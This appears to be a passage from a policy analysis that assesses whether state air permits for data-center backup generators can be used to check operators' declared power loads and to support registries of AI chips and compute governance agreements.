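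In the United States, the EIA's proposed survey would begin in 2027. According to Voltgrid News, the notice doesn't list the questions or state whether companies must answer. The agency's earlier pilots give some idea of what the survey might cover. In March 2026, the EIA identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and planned to ask each about at least one data center (EIA, 2026). Kearney reports that the initial questions covered whether a site has backup power and what fuel it uses. The answers would show that generators exist but not how large they are.

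The EIA's administrator has since described the pilots in a letter as a step toward a mandatory national survey. The letter also lists on-site generation among the agency's topics. A lawsuit could still delay the survey, as one did the agency's 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners. ARI wants Congress to require a breakdown of each facility's consumption. If the breakdown separated servers from cooling, an official would no longer have to assume a PUE.

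The EIA would collect the answers under a federal confidentiality law that restricts them to statistical uses. Its staff could compare the answers with public permits to improve the survey, but probably couldn't pass a suspicious answer to an enforcement agency.

Other US schemes collect the figures from utilities. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two. Congress passed a bill on December 1, 2026 requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an annual report that utilities complete. Federal regulators have also approved a registry of large customers in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that under PJM's plan, large users could have their power cut during shortages.

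| Scheme | Who reports | Smallest site covered | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union database | Operator | 500 kW of installed IT power | IT power, annual energy, redundancy |
| EIA survey (proposed) | Operator | 1 MW of IT design capacity | Energy use and site characteristics |
| PJM registry | Utility | 50 MW of load | Large customers and their load |

A permit could help PJM find customers missing from its registry. Virginia first permitted Amazon's IAD-180 with 65.6 megawatts of generators. At the ratios in the California filings, its peak facility load would be 50 to 56 megawatts, just over the threshold. At a ratio of 1.5, the load would be 44 megawatts, below the threshold. PJM couldn't settle a case this close from the permit, but a finished site with 250 megawatts of fully backed-up load clearly belongs in the registry.

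State efforts to collect information from data centers are uneven. Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on connecting large customers to the grid, requires customers of 75 megawatts or more to give their utility information about on-site backup generators. But Martinez (2026) reports in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* that fewer than a third of companies responded when a Texas agency surveyed data centers about their water use. A list of permit holders would help officials see which companies had failed to reply.

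Grid operators may soon have another reason to ask about generators directly. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren, seven technology companies pledged in March 2026 to make their backup generation available when power is scarce. A grid operator would need to know the generators' ratings to count on that capacity, and could check the ratings the companies report against their permits.

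### Proposed registries of AI chips

Some researchers want governments to register AI chips under an international agreement to limit dangerous AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include electricity monitoring. The comparison mentions building permits as one way to find hidden sites but doesn't discuss permits for backup generators.

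Under these agreements, most existing chips would enter the system when operators declared them. Inspectors would then have to find the undeclared chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the hardest part to enforce as the size limit falls.

Air permits are useless for checking compliance when the limit on chips is very low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 1 kilowatt each, including the rest of the server, they would draw about 16 kilowatts, less than 1% of what one large data-center generator can supply.

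Permits could help detect larger clusters. Under Virginia's emission thresholds, a site needs a permit once it has about four 2.5-megawatt engines without emission controls. These could support an IT load of at most about 7 megawatts, or some 7,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, so a permit might reveal a site slightly too small to identify from orbit. However, the satellite figure comes from a single study, and an operator trying to hide could do without backup generators.

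### How independent a permit is

The operator supplies the figures in both the permit application and the declaration. An honest company would probably take them from the same engineering drawings, so a match mostly shows that its paperwork is consistent, and the drawings could still contain a mistake.

A permit is stronger evidence than a declaration when an operator is dishonest. The company filed the permit application earlier, with a different agency, and officials can check the generators through inspections, engine tests and serial numbers. Under the Clean Air Act, knowingly making a false material statement in a required filing is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

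These safeguards work mainly against listing too few engines or understating their size. An operator that lists too many engines faces little risk, because it can leave the extras uninstalled. A low generator total is therefore stronger evidence that the site can back up only a limited load than a high total is that the load is large.

Applicants often have reason to ask for more than they need at first. Approval can take months, and including future buildings in the original application can avoid another wait.

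Other rules encourage operators to report smaller numbers. California's exemption gives applicants a reason to state a load below 100 megawatts. The generator fee that Virginia's Senate finance committee proposed in 2026 would have cost the owner of 250 megawatts of Tier 2 generators about $11 million a year. Such a fee would also encourage operators to drop unused generators from their permits, making the permits a better guide to load.

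A developer competing for grid capacity may overstate its power needs. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that special tariffs for large customers are among the measures taking shape to weed out speculative projects. A company facing a limit on AI computing would instead want to understate its power needs.

A company that wants to understate its peak facility load can also declare a figure consistent with its permit. With 250 megawatts of generators, it could declare any load from 125 to 238 megawatts and cite a redundancy design that other data centers use. Even if the permit is accurate, the company could understate its load by almost half. An official could narrow that range by asking for the site's electrical diagram, which shows how the generators connect to the load.

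If governments announced that they would use permits this way, developers of new sites could adapt by installing batteries instead of some generators or dividing a campus among several companies. Operators of existing sites would find this harder because they have already bought their engines and their old permits are public.

### Three declarations for one site

Suppose an operator must declare its peak facility load, and its permit lists 100 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, for a total of 250 megawatts. At the ratios in the California filings, the peak load would be 191 to 212 megawatts.

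| Declared peak facility load | Generator-to-load ratio | Comparison with the permit | First follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 1.25 | Matches the California filings | Check that both documents cover the same buildings and type of load |
| 100 MW | 2.5 | Too low for spare generators alone to explain | Find out how many generators are installed |
| 400 MW | 0.63 | More than the generators can carry | Look for other permits, batteries or a power plant |

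One would expect the operator of a finished site with one spare in every five generators to declare 200 megawatts. A declaration of 180 or 220 megawatts would be just as normal, because operators differ in how many spares they buy.

The official should still check whether the operator's 200 megawatts referred to IT load or the whole facility. If it was IT load, the whole facility would need 240 to 300 megawatts, and the generators would have almost no spare capacity or be too small.

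A permit can also match a false declaration. An operator that backs up only half of a 400-megawatt load could declare 200 megawatts, which would agree with the generator capacity on its permit. Partial backup is plausible for an AI site, since the diesel generators at Abilene would cover only 58% of the peak load of the first two buildings. To catch operators who had chosen their figures to fit their permits, inspectors would need to visit a few matching sites at random.

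If an operator declares a load of 100 megawatts but has permits for 250 megawatts of generators, the permits exceed even the 200 megawatts that a fully duplicated design would need. The most likely explanation is that the operator hasn't finished the campus. In Virginia, permitted generators had about four times the capacity of the data-center load in 2024, so a ratio of 2.5 would be ordinary there. The operator might also have declared its current demand instead of its design peak, or the official checking the declaration might have counted a replaced permit twice.

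Installation notices would help distinguish these cases. If the operator has installed only 50 generators, the capacity in place is 125 megawatts and the declaration looks normal. If all 100 are there, the official would next ask the utility for the site's highest metered demand over the past year. Low demand could mean tenants haven't filled the building, which the official could confirm by visiting.

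A discrepancy between the permit and the declaration is most informative at an old, full site whose operating permit lists installed engines and covers exactly the buildings declared. An unexplained difference of 100 megawatts at such a site would justify an inspection. At the density Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, 100 megawatts of facility load could run about 86,000 H100 equivalents.

If the operator declares 400 megawatts, the generators can't carry the load, so the official should look for another source of power during an outage or for generators missing from the total. The site might have batteries, which need no air permit, or gas turbines under a separate permit. The state might have redacted part of the generator list. The operator might also accept that some of its computing would stop in an outage, or it might have declared the load of a whole campus when only the early buildings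 have permits.

An official looking for hidden computing would have less reason to worry about this declaration, since the operator has claimed more power than the permit suggests. A grid planner would take it more seriously, because if the operator exaggerated to reserve capacity, the utility could build equipment that nobody uses. The connection agreement would be the best place to check for such exaggeration.

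Later filings could reveal more than a single comparison. If the operator installed another 100 megawatts of generators but declared the same peak for three years, differences between companies' redundancy designs would no longer explain the gap. The operator might have added spares or prepared for a building that opened late, but it should be able to show that it did.

Annual energy use provides another check, and it doesn't require a permit. A site with a peak of 100 megawatts can use at most 876,000 megawatt-hours in a year. If an operator declared that peak but reported using 1.2 million megawatt-hours, the average load would be 137 megawatts, so at least one of the two declarations must be wrong.

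### Existence, control, power and computing

Permits are good evidence that someone plans a data center at a particular address. To show that the data center exists, a researcher needs an installation notice, a list of installed engines or a recent image. The absence of a permit proves very little, as xAI's turbines in Southaven showed.

Officials can usually use permits to trace control of a site to its legal owner or developer, but often no further. At Abilene, a rule about AI training would apply most directly to OpenAI, but an official starting from the generator records would first find the developer, Crusoe, and would need contracts to get any further.

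Power is what permits measure best. For a finished site with full backup, they can narrow the peak facility load to a useful range.

Permits contain almost no information about AI computing. Based on the California filings, 250 megawatts of generators would support an IT load of about 128 to 178 megawatts. If AI chips used all of that load, Epoch AI's estimates for older and newer buildings at Google Omaha imply 65,000 to 250,000 H100 equivalents. A building with only ordinary servers could have the same generator permit and close to zero AI capacity.

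Similarly, electricity records don't show what the power is used for. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a factory, a large hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine. The EIA has identified 137 mining sites in the United States, with an estimated capacity of 10,275 megawatts. A permit that describes the site as a data center rules out a hospital, but the site could still be used mainly to store data.

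Permits can locate data centers and indicate their power capacity, and chip sales records could help by showing who owns the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them but has identified the facilities that house only 15% of them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. An investigator who knew that a company owned 100,000 chips could use permits to find buildings with enough power for them. Inspectors would still have to go inside to confirm that the chips were there.

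### Permits as a first screen

The best argument for using permits is that they are cheap and already exist. The EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year, far too many sites to inspect. Business Insider has already collected permits for 1,416 data centers. The two groups would not match exactly, but an analyst in an office could compare many of the declarations with permits, without the operators' cooperation or knowledge. The analyst could then send inspectors only to the sites with the largest unexplained differences.

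The first objection is that the test could raise false alarms. If declarations covered current load, much of Northern Virginia could be flagged simply because its campuses are unfinished. An agency would waste much of its effort if it investigated every flagged campus, but if it learned to ignore high ratios, it might miss an operator that was lying.

More seriously, permits seem to work worst at some of the largest AI sites. Some have only partial backup, others run on their own turbines, and the Southaven site ran for months on turbines without an air permit. A screen reliable for ordinary data centers could make officials overconfident about the sites that matter most for AI policy.

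The method is also weaker outside the United States. The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive requires a permit for combustion plants with a total heat input of 50 megawatts or more, which is equivalent to about 20 megawatts of electrical output from diesel generators. National or regional agencies hold the permit files, so a researcher would have to collect them from many offices and convert heat input to electrical output before comparing sites. Outsiders couldn't use the method in a country that keeps these files secret.

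For an international agreement, the bigger difficulty is that the government issuing the permit is also a party to the agreement. An air permit can be a check on a company because a separate public agency holds it, but a state could exempt a secret data center from permitting or withhold the file. Permits would therefore be useful mainly for finding companies that had hidden a site from their own government.

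### Meters and connection agreements

In *Beyond PUE*, Sultana and Ahmed (2026) propose a scale for judging evidence about data centers' environmental effects. Level 0 is no public data, level 1 is an operator's projection, level 2 is an enforceable cap without independent metering, level 3 is a utility's meter, and level 4 is an independent auditor with direct access to the site's measurements. An air permit is closest to level 2, although it caps pollution rather than electricity.

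Two examples from Illinois concern water rather than power, but they show why the distinction between a limit and a measurement matters. Developers of a planned campus in Yorkville first projected that it would use 500,000 gallons a day. By July 2026, after a change to the cooling design, the projection was 42,500. The city can penalize use above a daily cap, but the cap doesn't reveal actual use. In DeKalb, city staff read the water meter at Meta's data center, so the city knows how much the site uses.

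An electricity meter is the best evidence of what a data center draws from the grid, because the utility uses it for billing and has little reason to understate the reading. If an operator declared 100 megawatts, a metered peak of 190 megawatts would disprove the declaration regardless of the number of generators. But meter readings are usually confidential, and they don't show how much a half-empty building could draw later.

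A connection agreement gives the maximum power the utility has agreed to supply, so it better matches a declared design peak. The utility also has to build transformers and lines to deliver that maximum. But agreements can cover far more capacity than has been built, as Dominion's 51 gigawatts of data-center contracts show. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Department of Energy has called for continuous tracking of whether large projects enter service, shrink or are canceled.

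Neither record covers power that a site generates for itself. Vantage's VA2 has run mainly on its own turbines since 2024, so a utility's electricity records would greatly understate its use. The gas supplier's meter would be more helpful there, because multiplying the energy in the gas by the turbines' efficiency would give the electricity they produced. The air permit would identify the turbines whose efficiency is needed.
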